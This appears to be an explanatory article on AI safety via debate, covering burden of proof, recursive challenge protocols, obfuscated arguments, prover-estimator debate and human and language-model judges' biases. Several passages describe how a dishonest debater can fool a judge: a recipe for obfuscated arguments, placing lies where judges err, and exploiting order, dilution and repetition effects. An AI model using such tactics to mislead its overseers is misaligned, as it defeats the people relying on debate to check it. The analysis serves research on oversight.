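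*The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) studies this problem with two opposed parties. An arbitrator has to decide how much a defendant owes a plaintiff, and each party may have evidence that the true figure is above or below certain amounts. The parties can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. Because the arbitrator can't check what they know, unravelling doesn't occur. In the equilibrium Shin describes, each party presents only the evidence that helps its case, and how the arbitrator should decide depends on how well informed each party is likely to be.

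Suppose the loss was either $20,000 or $60,000, with equal probability. If it was $60,000, there is a 90 percent chance that the plaintiff has a document proving it. If it was $20,000, there is only a 30 percent chance that the defendant can prove it. If neither produces any proof, the odds of the higher figure are 0.1 to 0.7, a probability of 12.5 percent, so the arbitrator should award $20,000. The plaintiff carries the burden of proof because a plaintiff with a good case would probably have been able to prove it.

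This rule gives the wrong result in 5 percent of cases, when the loss was $60,000 and the plaintiff has no document. Suppose instead that the arbitrator investigates alone and would find proof 60 percent of the time whichever party is right, which is the average of the two parties' chances. If the arbitrator finds nothing, the odds are still even and the arbitrator has to guess, so the result is wrong in 20 percent of all cases. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, proves more generally that hearing both parties is strictly better than investigating alone, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are, because the arbitrator can allocate the burden of proof.

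In this example, the arbitrator has to know which party is better informed. Otherwise, the odds are even again when both parties stay silent, and the error rate goes back up to 20 percent.

Two AI debaters may be copies of the same model and know the same things, but one side's case may still be much easier to prove. With the fifteen-step proof, it makes sense to put the burden of proof on the low side, which only has to show one wrong step. Suppose each step is 95 percent reliable, so 46 percent of proofs are correct. Suppose also that when a proof has a wrong step, the low side finds it 90 percent of the time and always shows it if found. If the low side has a turn and doesn't show a wrong step, that alone should make the judge 90 percent sure that the proof is correct, compared with 60 percent for a naive judge after five rounds.

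A judge who treats the low side's silence as evidence that a proof is correct depends heavily on that side's skill at finding faulty proofs. If the low side finds only half of them, its silence should make the judge only 63 percent sure of the proof. A judge who overestimates the low side's skill will accept too many bad proofs.

### Two arguments about five aspects

Glazer and Rubinstein design rules that make silence informative. Their listener, as before, hears only two arguments about which outcome most of the five aspects favour. If each side made one argument and the listener simply counted them, there would be a tie in 30 of the 32 possible states. A coin toss would then give the wrong outcome in 15 states on average. The best rules do much better:

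| Procedure | A rule with the fewest mistakes | Mistaken states |
|---|---|---|
| One debater makes two arguments | The debater wins with any two of aspects 1, 2 and 3, or with both 4 and 5 | 4 |
| Each debater makes one argument at the same time | With the aspects in a circle, debater 2 wins by naming a neighbour of debater 1's aspect | 5 |
| Debater 1 argues, then debater 2 replies | Debater 2 wins only with certain replies | 3 |

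The figure for simultaneous arguments is an average. There are ten difficult states, and the listener gets each of them wrong half the time.

When debater 2 replies, the listener decides as follows:

| Debater 1 shows that this aspect is in their favour | Debater 2 wins only by showing one of these |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

If debater 1 opens with aspect 2 and debater 2 can't reply with 3 or 5, those two aspects must also favour debater 1. Debater 1 then has three aspects, a majority, although the listener has seen only one of them. If debater 1 opens with aspect 1 and debater 2 doesn't reply with 2, the listener knows about only two aspects and may make a mistake. Debater 1 wrongly wins if only aspects 1 and 2, or only 3 and 4, are favourable, and wrongly loses if only 1, 3 and 5 are.

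The judge can learn something even from a losing reply. Suppose debater 1 opens with aspect 1, and debater 2, who can't use aspect 2, replies with the first available aspect after it. If that is aspect 3, there is a 75 percent chance that debater 1 is right. If it is aspect 4 or 5, the judge can be certain that debater 1 is right, because debater 2 would have used aspect 3 if possible.

Under this rule, neither aspect 1 nor aspect 3 is a good reply to the other. The listener therefore can't say which is the stronger argument, because that depends on which came first. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule in their model has a pair like this.

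They suspect that people already reason in a similar way. They asked 38 students to choose a reply to evidence that education in Bangkok had got worse. The students could cite evidence that it had improved in one of four cities: Mexico City, Manila, Cairo or Brussels. Half chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21 percent. When Amsterdam replaced Bangkok in the question, 78 percent of another 62 students chose Brussels. The cities' locations were irrelevant to the question, but a debater who answers Bangkok with Cairo seems to admit that education had not improved in Manila.

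This habit is a rough substitute for the optimal rule. A listener who requires only that the reply come from the same region, Far East or elsewhere, decides wrongly in seven states. Glazer and Rubinstein think real debates rarely use the optimal rule because it is hard to state in ordinary language.

A fixed order can also help when there is only one speaker. Glazer and Rubinstein describe an earlier model by Fishman and Hagerty, in which a speaker has several equally reliable signals about whether a product is good or bad, but can show only one. Suppose there are ten signals, each right two thirds of the time, and the listener initially thinks the product is equally likely to be good or bad. If the speaker may pick any favourable signal, the listener learns almost nothing, because even a bad product has at least one favourable signal 98 percent of the time. If the listener instead numbers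 the signals and takes signal 4 to mean that signals 1, 2 and 3 were unfavourable, the speaker does best to show the first favourable one. The listener then believes the product is good with 67 percent probability after seeing signal 1, 50 percent after signal 2 and 20 percent after signal 4.

In all of these designs, the listener has a complete list of what each side could have said and knows that the debaters have the facts. Suppose instead that debater 2 has only an 80 percent chance of knowing how aspect 2 turned out. If debater 2 doesn't use aspect 2 in reply to aspect 1, the chance that aspect 2 favours debater 1 is 83 percent instead of 100. If neither the listener nor the debaters have a list, as with the possible objections to a new medical treatment, the listener can't tell which reply is missing.

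Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a procedure that makes no mistakes. Debater 1 names three aspects as favourable without proving any of them, and debater 2 wins only by showing that one of the three is unfavourable. The listener checks at most one fact and accepts the rest because debater 2 didn't challenge them. But if debater 2 knows each aspect only 80 percent of the time, a list with one false item will go unchallenged one time in five.

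## Debates in which claims can be broken down and challenged

In a feature debate, a debater can only reveal one small fact per turn, which isn't how people usually argue. Kovařík and Carey describe an example in which debaters challenge each other's claims. Two debaters disagree about whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, and the judge can look at only one pixel. One debater says that the brown patch in the middle is the dog's ear, and the other says that it is a collar on a white cat. They continue until one of them contradicts their own answer or an earlier statement, or makes a claim specific enough for the judge to check, such as the colour of one pixel.

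Kovařík and Carey leave large claims like these out of their model, although they think debate may depend on them. The commenter on the Alignment Forum considered this omission the model's main weakness. In a feature debate, the judge learns only from the facts the debaters reveal, so a short debate can't contain much evidence. If debaters can make large claims and challenge each other's, a short debate can represent a whole tree of arguments without the debaters having to make most of them.

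Challenges also make it harder to stall. In the vaccine debate, the honest debater needed two turns to answer each of four accusations, but had fewer than eight turns. With challenges, the honest debater can claim that every accusation has an answer, and the opponent has to choose one to dispute. If the opponent chooses the power cut, the honest debater claims that a nurse moved every box, and the opponent has to choose a box. The honest debater then shows the record for that box, which settles the dispute however many accusations and boxes there are.

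Kovařík replied that under any rules a judge can still follow only a limited number of steps, and that some true claims will need more. He also wondered whether debaters would have to commit to more claims at once than a judge could understand. Researchers have since worked out how many steps challenges can save, and for which claims they save very few.

### A thousand switches and ten challenges

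Suppose the lamp from the earlier example, which is lit if an odd number of switches are up, has 1,000 switches instead of six. A feature debate about it needs 1,000 rounds.

Now suppose Alice can make claims about groups of switches and Bob can challenge them. Alice says that an odd number of switches are up, when the number is even. She then has to say whether the number in each half is odd or even, and her two answers have to fit her claim about the total. Exactly one of them must be false, because two true answers or two false ones would give an even total. Bob names the false one, and Alice has to divide that half in the same way.

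Each challenge roughly halves the disputed group, so ten challenges reduce 1,000 switches to one. If Alice's original claim was false, she has by then made a false claim about that one switch, and the judge looks at it. If her original claim was true, she can answer truthfully every time, and she wins no matter which halves Bob chooses. A million switches would take 20 challenges.

The debate saves time only for the judge, who looks at one switch. Bob has to know which half is false each time, so he must already have counted the switches.

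Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She claims 15 up to 50, which is right, and 11 from 51 to 100, which is one too many. Bob challenges the second half, and after five more challenges Alice has to defend the claim that 91 is prime. The judge only has to add up Alice's numbers and notice that 91 is 7 × 13. For the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, the debate would take about 100 challenges, although nobody could test all those numbers one by one.

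Irving and colleagues describe the power of debate using computational complexity, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge limited to polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, can solve problems in the class P without help. If one system supplies a solution for the judge to check, the judge can also decide problems in NP. With two perfect debaters and a polynomial number of rounds, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. One example is perfect play in a version of Go with a turn limit. If the number of rounds stays fixed however long the question is, debate covers only a lower level of a hierarchy inside PSPACE. The commenter thought that feature debate can solve only problems in P, because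 the judge uses only the evidence in the transcript. Irving and colleagues call their results analogies, since real debaters don't have unlimited computing power.

### What the judge reads and what Alice writes

Alice can also commit to all her claims at the start, as in the earlier circuit example, where she writes down every gate's output and Bob names a faulty gate. Bob can also win by naming the final gate if her value there contradicts her answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that for a circuit of any size, the debate query complexity (the number of bits the judge has to read) is at most

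log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits.

| Gates in the circuit | Bits Alice writes | Bits the judge reads |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 13 |
| about a million | about a million | 23 |
| about a billion | about a billion | 33 |

When the circuit doubles in size, Alice's work doubles, but the judge has to read only one more bit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the judge's reading can grow this slowly for a wide range of problems. The problems that debate can decide while the judge's reading grows no faster than the logarithm of the question's length are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a slight extension of PSPACE.

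These results limit only how much the judge reads, and the debaters may have to write far more. If a word limit stops Alice halfway through a million gates, she never reaches the final gate, and the judge has no answer to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a debate in which the judge reads *ℓ* bits never needs more than 2^*ℓ* rounds, but for 23 bits that is still about eight million. So even if the judge needs to read only 23 bits, a debate with 23 statements may not be reliable.

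When the steps are matters of human judgment instead of logic gates, Alice has to write an argument that a person could check at every point. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols of this type in which an honest debater needs only a reasonable number of steps, even against a dishonest one who can use exponentially more. The 2018 framework had assumed that honest debaters could carry out exponentially long computations. The later paper on prover-estimator debate gives the example of a large software change, for which Alice would have to document how and why every part of the code works. Bob can then find a mistake by reading the documentation. If Alice may summarise instead, she writes much less, but Bob may no longer be able to find the mistake.

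### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe debates between people on physics questions about icebergs, trains and a ball on a string. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a false answer. Both debaters knew the argument contained a mistake, but neither knew where it was. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

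One example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice still claims that it is prime, because it has no factors below some number *X* and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. If he could always tell, he could keep halving the range until he found a factor, and the security of RSA encryption depends on people being unable to do that. If he guesses, he has to guess right about a thousand times in a row to find a factor.

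The debate about the switches has the same structure and rules, and Bob wins it easily because he can count switches. In this debate, the liar has the advantage because Bob can't factor large numbers.

The judge can't safely take Bob's word that there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long argument that is correct. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it is probably sound, another who says it probably isn't, and a step that turns out to be right when somebody checks it. Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example itself would defeat a debate, because an honest debater could probably explain why a mistake in the proof of the fast test would be easier to find. They found no such difference in the physics debates.

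Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe for obfuscated arguments. The dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater assumes it, uses it to support the answer, and repeats. Eventually the debater has assumed enough plausible falsehoods to prove almost anything. Honest arguments can look much the same. Two that Barnes and Christiano wrote out had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument expanded.

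Obfuscation also makes Bob's silence useless as evidence. In the fifteen-step proof with steps that are each 95 percent reliable, the judge starts out 46 percent sure that the proof is correct. If Bob would find a wrong step nine times out of ten, the judge can become 90 percent sure when he finds nothing. If obfuscation means he would find it only one time in a thousand, the judge's belief stays at 46 percent.

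Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust a large argument if it is still small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or if it is robust enough to be right unless it contains many flaws.

### An opponent who only has to be unsure

Prover-estimator debate makes Bob's task easier because he no longer has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. She gains only if she is right about the direction, and the gain depends on the size of his error. At the last level, the judge's verdict replaces Bob's estimate.

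Suppose Alice has hidden one false sub-claim among ten, and neither she nor Bob knows which it is. Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 0.1. If she hides the mistake again at the next level, he is off by about 0.01. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from an argument she doesn't understand herself.

But a dishonest Bob can do the same to an honest Alice. If all ten sub-claims are true and her conclusion needs all of them, he can again give each a 90 percent probability of being true and insist that the conclusion is false. His numbers are consistent, because they describe a case where exactly one of the ten is false and each is equally likely to be the false one. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only 10 percentage points on each sub-claim, so Alice gains little by exposing him.

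Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest Alice to use a stable argument. Suppose each sub-claim has a probability of at most *ε* of differing from its true value. The argument is *ρ*-stable if the probability that the conclusion changes is then at most

*ρ* × *ε*,

however the errors are connected. (*ρ* is the Greek letter rho.) For a conclusion that needs all ten sub-claims, an *ε* of 0.1 is enough to make the conclusion certainly false, so *ρ* is 10. Now suppose the conclusion is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. To overturn it, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong. Bob would have to give each of them a 25 percent chance of being wrong, so *ρ* is 4. An error of 0.25 gives an honest Alice much more to gain than an error of 0.1.

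The first version of the paper, from 2025, defined stability with conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 revision uses the overall probability of each sub-claim, as described above.

Alice loses with a true claim if she can find only unstable arguments for it, because the judge can't tell them from obfuscated ones. Bob doesn't need stability to beat a false claim. The protocol is also limited because Bob's success is an average over many questions and his strategy depends on Alice's. The bound on his computing contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims at each level. This factor is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten.

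### Testing how fragile an argument is

Li and colleagues have since designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Before the debate, everyone agrees on how sub-claims combine into a conclusion (for example, by majority vote), the number of levels *d*, and a limit *ρ* on how fragile an argument may be. The debate then works as follows.

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She breaks her answer into *q* sub-claims and says which are true and which are false. If they don't add up to her answer, she loses.
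3. Bob calculates how fragile this argument is. If the result is above *ρ*, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation.
5. Alice defends what she said about that sub-claim by breaking it down in turn, and they repeat steps 2 to 4.
6. After *d* levels, a person judges the one sub-claim that is left. Alice wins if the person agrees with her about it, and otherwise Bob wins.

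Bob never has to know which sub-claims are false. He only has to understand how they combine.

Fractional block sensitivity measures how fragile an argument is. A block is a set of sub-claims, and it is sensitive if reversing all of Alice's answers in it would reverse her conclusion. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights in each sensitive block must add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that meets these conditions. It equals the smallest *ρ* for which the argument is *ρ*-stable.

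If a conclusion depends on every one of *n* true sub-claims, each sub-claim is a sensitive block by itself. Each therefore needs a weight of 1, so the total weight is *n*.

Suppose the question is decided by majority vote and Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support her. She needs 50, so her conclusion fails only if at least 17 of the 66 don't support her. Any 17 of them form a sensitive block, so each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17, and the other 33 studies get zero. The total is 66/17, or about 3.9. It approaches 4 as the number of studies grows, if exactly two thirds are in favour.

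| What Alice claims about 99 sub-claims | False ones needed to overturn her conclusion | Fractional block sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All are true, and all have to be | 1 | 99 |
| 50 are true, and a majority is enough | 1 | 50 |
| 60 are true, and a majority is enough | 11 | 5.5 |
| 66 are true, and a majority is enough | 17 | 3.9 |
| 99 are true, and a majority is enough | 50 | 2.0 |

With a limit of 4, Alice passes the test if she claims 66 supporting studies and fails if she claims 65.

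### How often Bob catches a false answer

Suppose Alice's answer is false but her argument passes both checks. Some of her sub-claims must then be wrong, since correct ones would have led to the correct answer. Correcting all the wrong ones would reverse her conclusion, so together they form a sensitive block, and their weights add up to at least 1. Bob picks each sub-claim with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight, which is at most *ρ*. So he picks a wrong one with probability at least 1/*ρ*.

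Alice now has to defend a false sub-claim, and the same reasoning applies at the next level. After *d* levels, the probability that the judge is looking at something false is at least

(1/*ρ*) × (1/*ρ*) × … × (1/*ρ*) = *ρ*^(−*d*),

unless Alice has already lost. In the example with 66 studies, at least 17 of them must be lies if the conclusion is false, and Bob finds one with a probability of 17/66, or 26 percent.

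With 99 sub-claims at each of three levels, Bob catches a false answer in at least one debate out of 4³ = 64 if the argument is robust, with a sensitivity of 4. If the argument is fragile because every sub-claim has to be true, the guarantee is only one in 99³ = 970,299, which is no better than picking one of the final sub-claims at random.

Even a one-in-64 chance of catching a false answer is low for a judge who wants a verdict. Suppose the judge thinks there is an even chance that Alice is right, and Alice then wins a three-level debate. An honest Alice always wins, but a dishonest one may win 63 times out of 64, so the judge should now be only 50.4 percent sure that Alice is right. To have a 95 percent chance of catching a false answer, the judge needs 191 debates about the same question. If every sub-claim has to be true, this takes about 2.9 million debates. A low rate can still be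 useful in training, because an honest Alice never loses and a dishonest one sometimes does.

Each extra level multiplies the number of debates by about four. At five levels, the guarantee is one in 1,024.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better under the same conditions. Suppose every step has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, all the final sub-claims are different questions, and the only way to learn whether one is true is to ask for a human judgment. To be right with a probability of at least 1 − *ε*, whether or not the claim is true, Bob and the judge together need at least

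(1 − 2*ε*) × *ρ*^*d*

human judgments. For an error of 5 percent, that is 58 judgments when *ρ* is 4 and there are three levels, and about 873,000 when every sub-claim has to be true. This bound holds even if Bob is honest and can see the whole argument.

The debate about 1,000 switches is also consistent with this. When Alice splits a group in two, reversing either of her answers reverses the total, so the sensitivity is 2. Ten levels of splitting give 2¹⁰ = 1,024, roughly the number of switches. Somebody has to check nearly all of them, and the judge can check just one only because Bob has already checked the rest.

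Kovařík expected some true claims to need more steps than a judge can follow. In these debates, those are the true claims with no robust argument. Suppose 60 of the 99 studies support the drug, and the limit on sensitivity is 4. An honest Alice who says so loses at once, because the sensitivity is 5.5. If she says that the drug lacks majority support, and claims that 66 studies don't support it, she passes the test. At least 27 of those 66 claims are lies, so in a one-level debate Bob catches her 41 percent of the time. She wins the other 59 percent, so the wrong answer is more likely to win a single debate. Over many debates both answers eventually lose, so the designer must allow a result of "undecided". Raising the limit to 6 would let the honest answer pass, but would also weaken the guarantee against false answers from one in 4 to one in 6 per level.

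A similar condition applies when there is no second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), a single system proves its answer to the judge. Li and colleagues explain that one version works when the answer stays the same even if a small share of the human judgments behind it are wrong. That version amounts to checking sub-claims with equal probabilities. In the example with 66 supporting studies, a checker who picks from all 99 studies finds a lie at least 17 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for Bob, who picks only from the 66 that matter.

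### When the last sub-claim is too hard to judge

All these guarantees require the debate to end with something the judge can check. If the debate about 1,000 switches stops after seven challenges instead of ten, up to eight switches are still in dispute. The judge can still decide correctly with time to look at all eight, but if the switches are fair, looking at only one tells the judge nothing, just as in a feature debate that is too short.

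In Li and colleagues' model, the last sub-claim is true if the human judgment says it is, so the judge can't be wrong about it by definition. A real judge can be. Suppose the sensitivity is 4, the debate has three levels, and the judge decides the last sub-claim wrongly with some probability, independently each time. An honest Alice then sometimes loses too:

| Judge's error rate on the last sub-claim | Honest Alice loses | Lying Alice loses at least | Debates needed to tell them apart |
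|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 191 |
| 1% | 1% | 2.5% | about 800 |
| 5% | 5% | 6.4% | about 3,000 |
| 20% | 20% | 20.9% | about 20,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | no number is enough |

The last column allows a 5 percent chance of mistaking one for the other. Even a lying Alice usually ends up defending a true sub-claim, so the judge's mistakes quickly outnumber the lies that Bob finds. Repeating the debate also helps less than the table suggests if the judge makes the same mistake about the same sub-claim every time. A dishonest Alice who knows the judge's weaknesses can put her lies where the judge is likely to miss them.

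Barnes and Christiano found that the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident about the final sub-claims for the honest debater to win, a requirement they thought was probably unreasonable. In the honest arguments they wrote out, the debaters' largest disagreement about a final sub-claim was between roughly 100 percent and 96 percent. Such small differences matter in a long argument, because a conclusion that needs 30 independent steps has a 74 percent chance of being true when each step is 99 percent certain, but only 29 percent when each is 96 percent certain.

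More levels make the last sub-claim easier to judge, but also give Bob more chances to pick a true sub-claim and miss the false one. With a sensitivity of 4, a judge who never errs needs 191 debates of three levels. If the debates stop after two levels and the judge errs 5 percent of the time on the larger sub-claims, roughly 250 are enough. If stopping early raises the error rate to 20 percent, the judge needs more than a thousand.

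## How human and AI judges actually combine arguments

The judge in the earlier sections knows how strong each argument is and combines the arguments correctly. People often combine evidence differently, and so do some language models. A few of these habits affect only the judge's confidence, but others change who wins, and some leave the verdict wrong even after the debaters have made every argument.

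### Adding and averaging

A judge who treats arguments as independent evidence adds up their strengths. In the 1960s, the psychologist Norman Anderson proposed that people take a weighted average instead. In his model, the final judgment is

(*w*₀*s*₀ + *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …)/(*w*₀ + *w*₁ + *w*₂ + …),

where *s*₀ is the judge's initial opinion, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the values of the pieces of information, and each *w* is a weight.

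Suppose a debater makes an argument with a strength of 2.0 and then adds one with a strength of 0.5. If the judge adds the strengths, the total rises from 2.0 to 2.5, and the judge's confidence in the debater's side rises from 88 to 92 percent. If the judge averages them and has no initial opinion, the average falls from 2.0 to 1.25, and confidence falls from 88 to 78 percent. The second argument therefore hurts the debater with a judge who averages, even though it is evidence for the debater's side.

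Anderson tested this by asking people how much they would like someone with a few listed traits. Two very favourable traits got a higher rating than the same two plus two mildly favourable ones, which adding can't explain. But four very favourable traits got a higher rating than two, which a plain average can't explain. An average that includes the person's initial opinion explains both results. If that opinion is neutral (0) and weighs as much as one argument, one argument with a value of 2.0 gives an average of 1.0, two such arguments give 1.33, and one of 2.0 with one of 0.5 gives 0.83.

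The earlier example with 24 independent arguments illustrates what averaging does to a debate. The "yes" side has three arguments, with strengths of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0. The "no" side has one with a strength of 1.2 and twenty with a strength of 0.5. The true probability of "yes" is 0.1 percent.

| Rounds | Judge adds | Judge averages everything said | Judge averages each side and compares |
|---|---|---|---|
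| 1 | 69% | 60% | 69% |
| 3 | 91% | 59% | 69% |
| 8 | 45% | 50% | 69% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 46% | 69% |

The judge in the third column averages the strengths of the arguments and counts an irrelevant remark as an argument of strength zero. Both sides use all their turns, so this judge divides by the same number whatever they say, and the debaters' best strategy is the same as with a judge who adds the strengths. If both judges start from even odds, they favour the same side at every debate length. But the averaging judge never becomes confident, and the error is still 0.46 when the debaters have no arguments left.

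In the last column, a weak argument lowers its own side's average, so each debater makes their strongest argument and keeps repeating it. The twenty small arguments never come up. The judge stays at 69 percent however long the debate runs, and the side with the single best argument wins.

Some language models add up evidence correctly, at least when the prompt states how reliable it is. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models six reports about a hidden yes/no fact, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65 percent chance of being right. The prompt stated the prior and how far reports from the same source depended on each other, so each problem had an exact answer. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of that answer in 743 of 744 cases, and GPT-6.1-sol did so in all 744.

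Two cheaper models did worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 weighted three agreeing independent reports as if there were about four. GPT-6 Luna moved only about 28 percent as far from the prior as the evidence justified, and its most common answer was the prior itself.

### Irrelevant remarks

In a feature debate, an irrelevant remark leaves the judge's belief unchanged. If the judge averages the arguments, however, an irrelevant remark moves the belief toward 50 percent. For example, if the log-odds are 2.0 after one argument, one irrelevant remark lowers them to 1.0, and three lower them to 0.5, which is a belief of 62 percent. This always helps the side that is behind, although irrelevant remarks alone can't take the belief past 50 percent.

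Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley reported this effect in people in 1981 and called it dilution. Their participants predicted a person's behaviour from an informative category the person belonged to. When participants also received details irrelevant to the behaviour, the category influenced their predictions less.

Later researchers disagreed about why dilution occurs. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, concluded from two experiments that the extra details had made the person seem less typical of the category. Details that made the person seem more typical could eliminate or reverse dilution. If they are right, a debater can dilute the other side's case only with irrelevant details that make it look unusual. A debater could also strengthen a case with irrelevant details that fit it.

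*The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes the effect partly to everyday conversation, where listeners assume that whatever a speaker mentions is relevant. Warning the judge that debaters may pad their turns might therefore help.

Most studies show only that people are less confident after the extra detail, so the wrong judgment could be the earlier one, when people may have been too confident. To compare each judgment with the correct answer, Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues, in *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, asked people to judge likelihood ratios for simple visual stimuli.

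Irrelevant material may affect AI judges less than human ones. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a model that checked answers for errors using a source document found 92 percent of them. Adding two, five or ten irrelevant documents lowered that rate by only 2 to 5 percentage points. Replacing the source with an irrelevant document did more harm, as the model then raised 69 percent more false alarms on error-free answers than it did with no document. Irrelevant material seems to do this judge little harm when the relevant material is also present, but a debate that stops early may end before the relevant material appears.

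### The first word and the last word

People's judgments often depend on the order in which they hear arguments, which wouldn't happen if they simply added up the strength of each one. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) describes a 1946 experiment in which Solomon Asch gave people a list of words describing a person, ordered from favourable to unfavourable or the reverse. The earlier words shaped the impression more, an effect psychologists call primacy. The opposite effect, recency, is giving too much weight to the latest evidence.

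Hogarth and Einhorn tried to explain both in 1992. In their model, an argument in favour closes some share of the gap between the judge's belief and certainty, and an argument against removes some share of the judge's current belief. Suppose the share is 60 percent and the judge starts at 50 percent. An argument in favour raises the belief to 80 percent, and an equally strong argument against then lowers it to 32 percent. In the opposite order, the belief falls to 20 percent and then rises to 68 percent. The judge ends up favouring whichever side spoke last, although the two arguments should cancel out.

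The model predicts recency when people revise their opinion after each item, and primacy when they give a single judgment at the end of a short, simple list. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites more recent work in which people again gave the latest outcome too much weight. Asking the judge for a probability after every round may therefore encourage recency.

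In actual debates, the first speaker sometimes has the advantage. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports 369 verdicts by human judges, who were right 63 percent of the time when the true side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. If a coin toss decided the order, these judges would be right only about 52 percent of the time. In the 72 debates where the experimenters hadn't tried to exploit any other bias, the judges were right 75 percent of the time when the true side spoke first and 32 percent when it spoke second.

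Other debates have favoured the second speaker. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write their arguments at the same time because they had seen this bias in earlier work. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), an AI jury gave the opposition 72 percent of 60 debates on topics meant to be balanced, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Designers therefore can't correct for order in advance, because they don't know which speaker it will favour.

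How language models weigh evidence depends heavily on whether they reason before answering. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed seven open-weight models one letter at a time and asked which of two letters had appeared more often, so every letter should have counted equally. When the models answered directly, the last few letters had far too much influence, the first had slightly too much, and those in the middle had very little. These answers were about as accurate as guesses. When the models reasoned first, they went back and counted, and weighted the letters nearly equally. The direct answers got worse and more confident over ten games, even though the models were told after each game whether they were right.

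Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, moved one strong biological result to different places in a list of ten. Putting it first instead of later changed the log-odds by only 0.03 decibans on average for GPT-5.6-sol and 0.27 for Claude Opus 5. At even odds, both changes are less than 2 percentage points.

Strong arguments can still mislead a judge when they come late. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) added misleading findings to medical cases, some strong and some weak. Strong findings raised the models' belief in a wrong diagnosis by 20 points more than weak ones did when added early, and by 26 points more when added after the true evidence was already sufficient.

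Kovařík and Carey's lemma about the best answers still holds in all these cases if the debaters can predict the judge, because it depends only on the judge's two final beliefs, one for each speaking order. If the judge favours the first speaker, a possibility Kovařík and Carey mention in a footnote, the two beliefs swap places, but the best answers still lie between them. The error is still at least half the distance between the two beliefs, so it is at least 0.18 in the example with beliefs of 32 and 68 percent.

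Most of the other guarantees fail if the judge discounts earlier arguments. Suppose a judge adds up the 24 arguments, but each new argument or remark makes all the earlier ones count 20 percent less. Both sides then save their strongest arguments for the end. After 21 rounds, the debaters have said everything, and the judge gives the claim a 65 percent probability if "no" speaks last and 85 percent if "yes" does. The twenty small arguments would be worth 10.0 in total to a judge who adds without discounting. With discounting, they are worth about 0.9 if "no" speaks last, so a longer debate doesn't help the side with many small points.

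A judge who discounts later arguments by 20 percent a turn produces the same two figures, but the advantage goes to the first speaker. Debaters facing this judge open with their strongest arguments, so the rule for stopping once the verdict is settled still works, although it fails with a judge who favours recent arguments.

The bound for arguments of declining importance applies only if the judge's answer stays within the range that the revealed facts allow. If invoices show that a house's land cost $150,000 and its walls $200,000, and everything else can add at most $10,000, the total must be between $350,000 and $360,000. A judge who discounts the land by 20 percent because it came up first may answer $320,000, which is at least $30,000 too low.

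### Repetition and length

In a feature debate, a debater can't reveal the same feature twice. Kovařík and Carey point out that in a real debate, software can block exact repetition, but the judge has to notice when a debater rephrases an old point. If the judge doesn't notice, the debater never runs out of arguments, and bounds based on the number of remaining facts no longer hold.

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave models documents that contradicted what they believed. Overall, paraphrases of the same evidence changed their answers more often than distinct evidence did. With Llama-3.1-70B, an older model, distinct evidence worked better when there were one or two documents, but paraphrases became relatively more effective as the number grew.

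Shao and colleagues tested the same weakness by varying only how much the reports from one source depended on each other. When three reports were complete copies, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them the weight of 2.9 independent reports. With even starting odds and no other evidence, that would make the judge about 86 percent confident instead of 65. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol handled the copies correctly.

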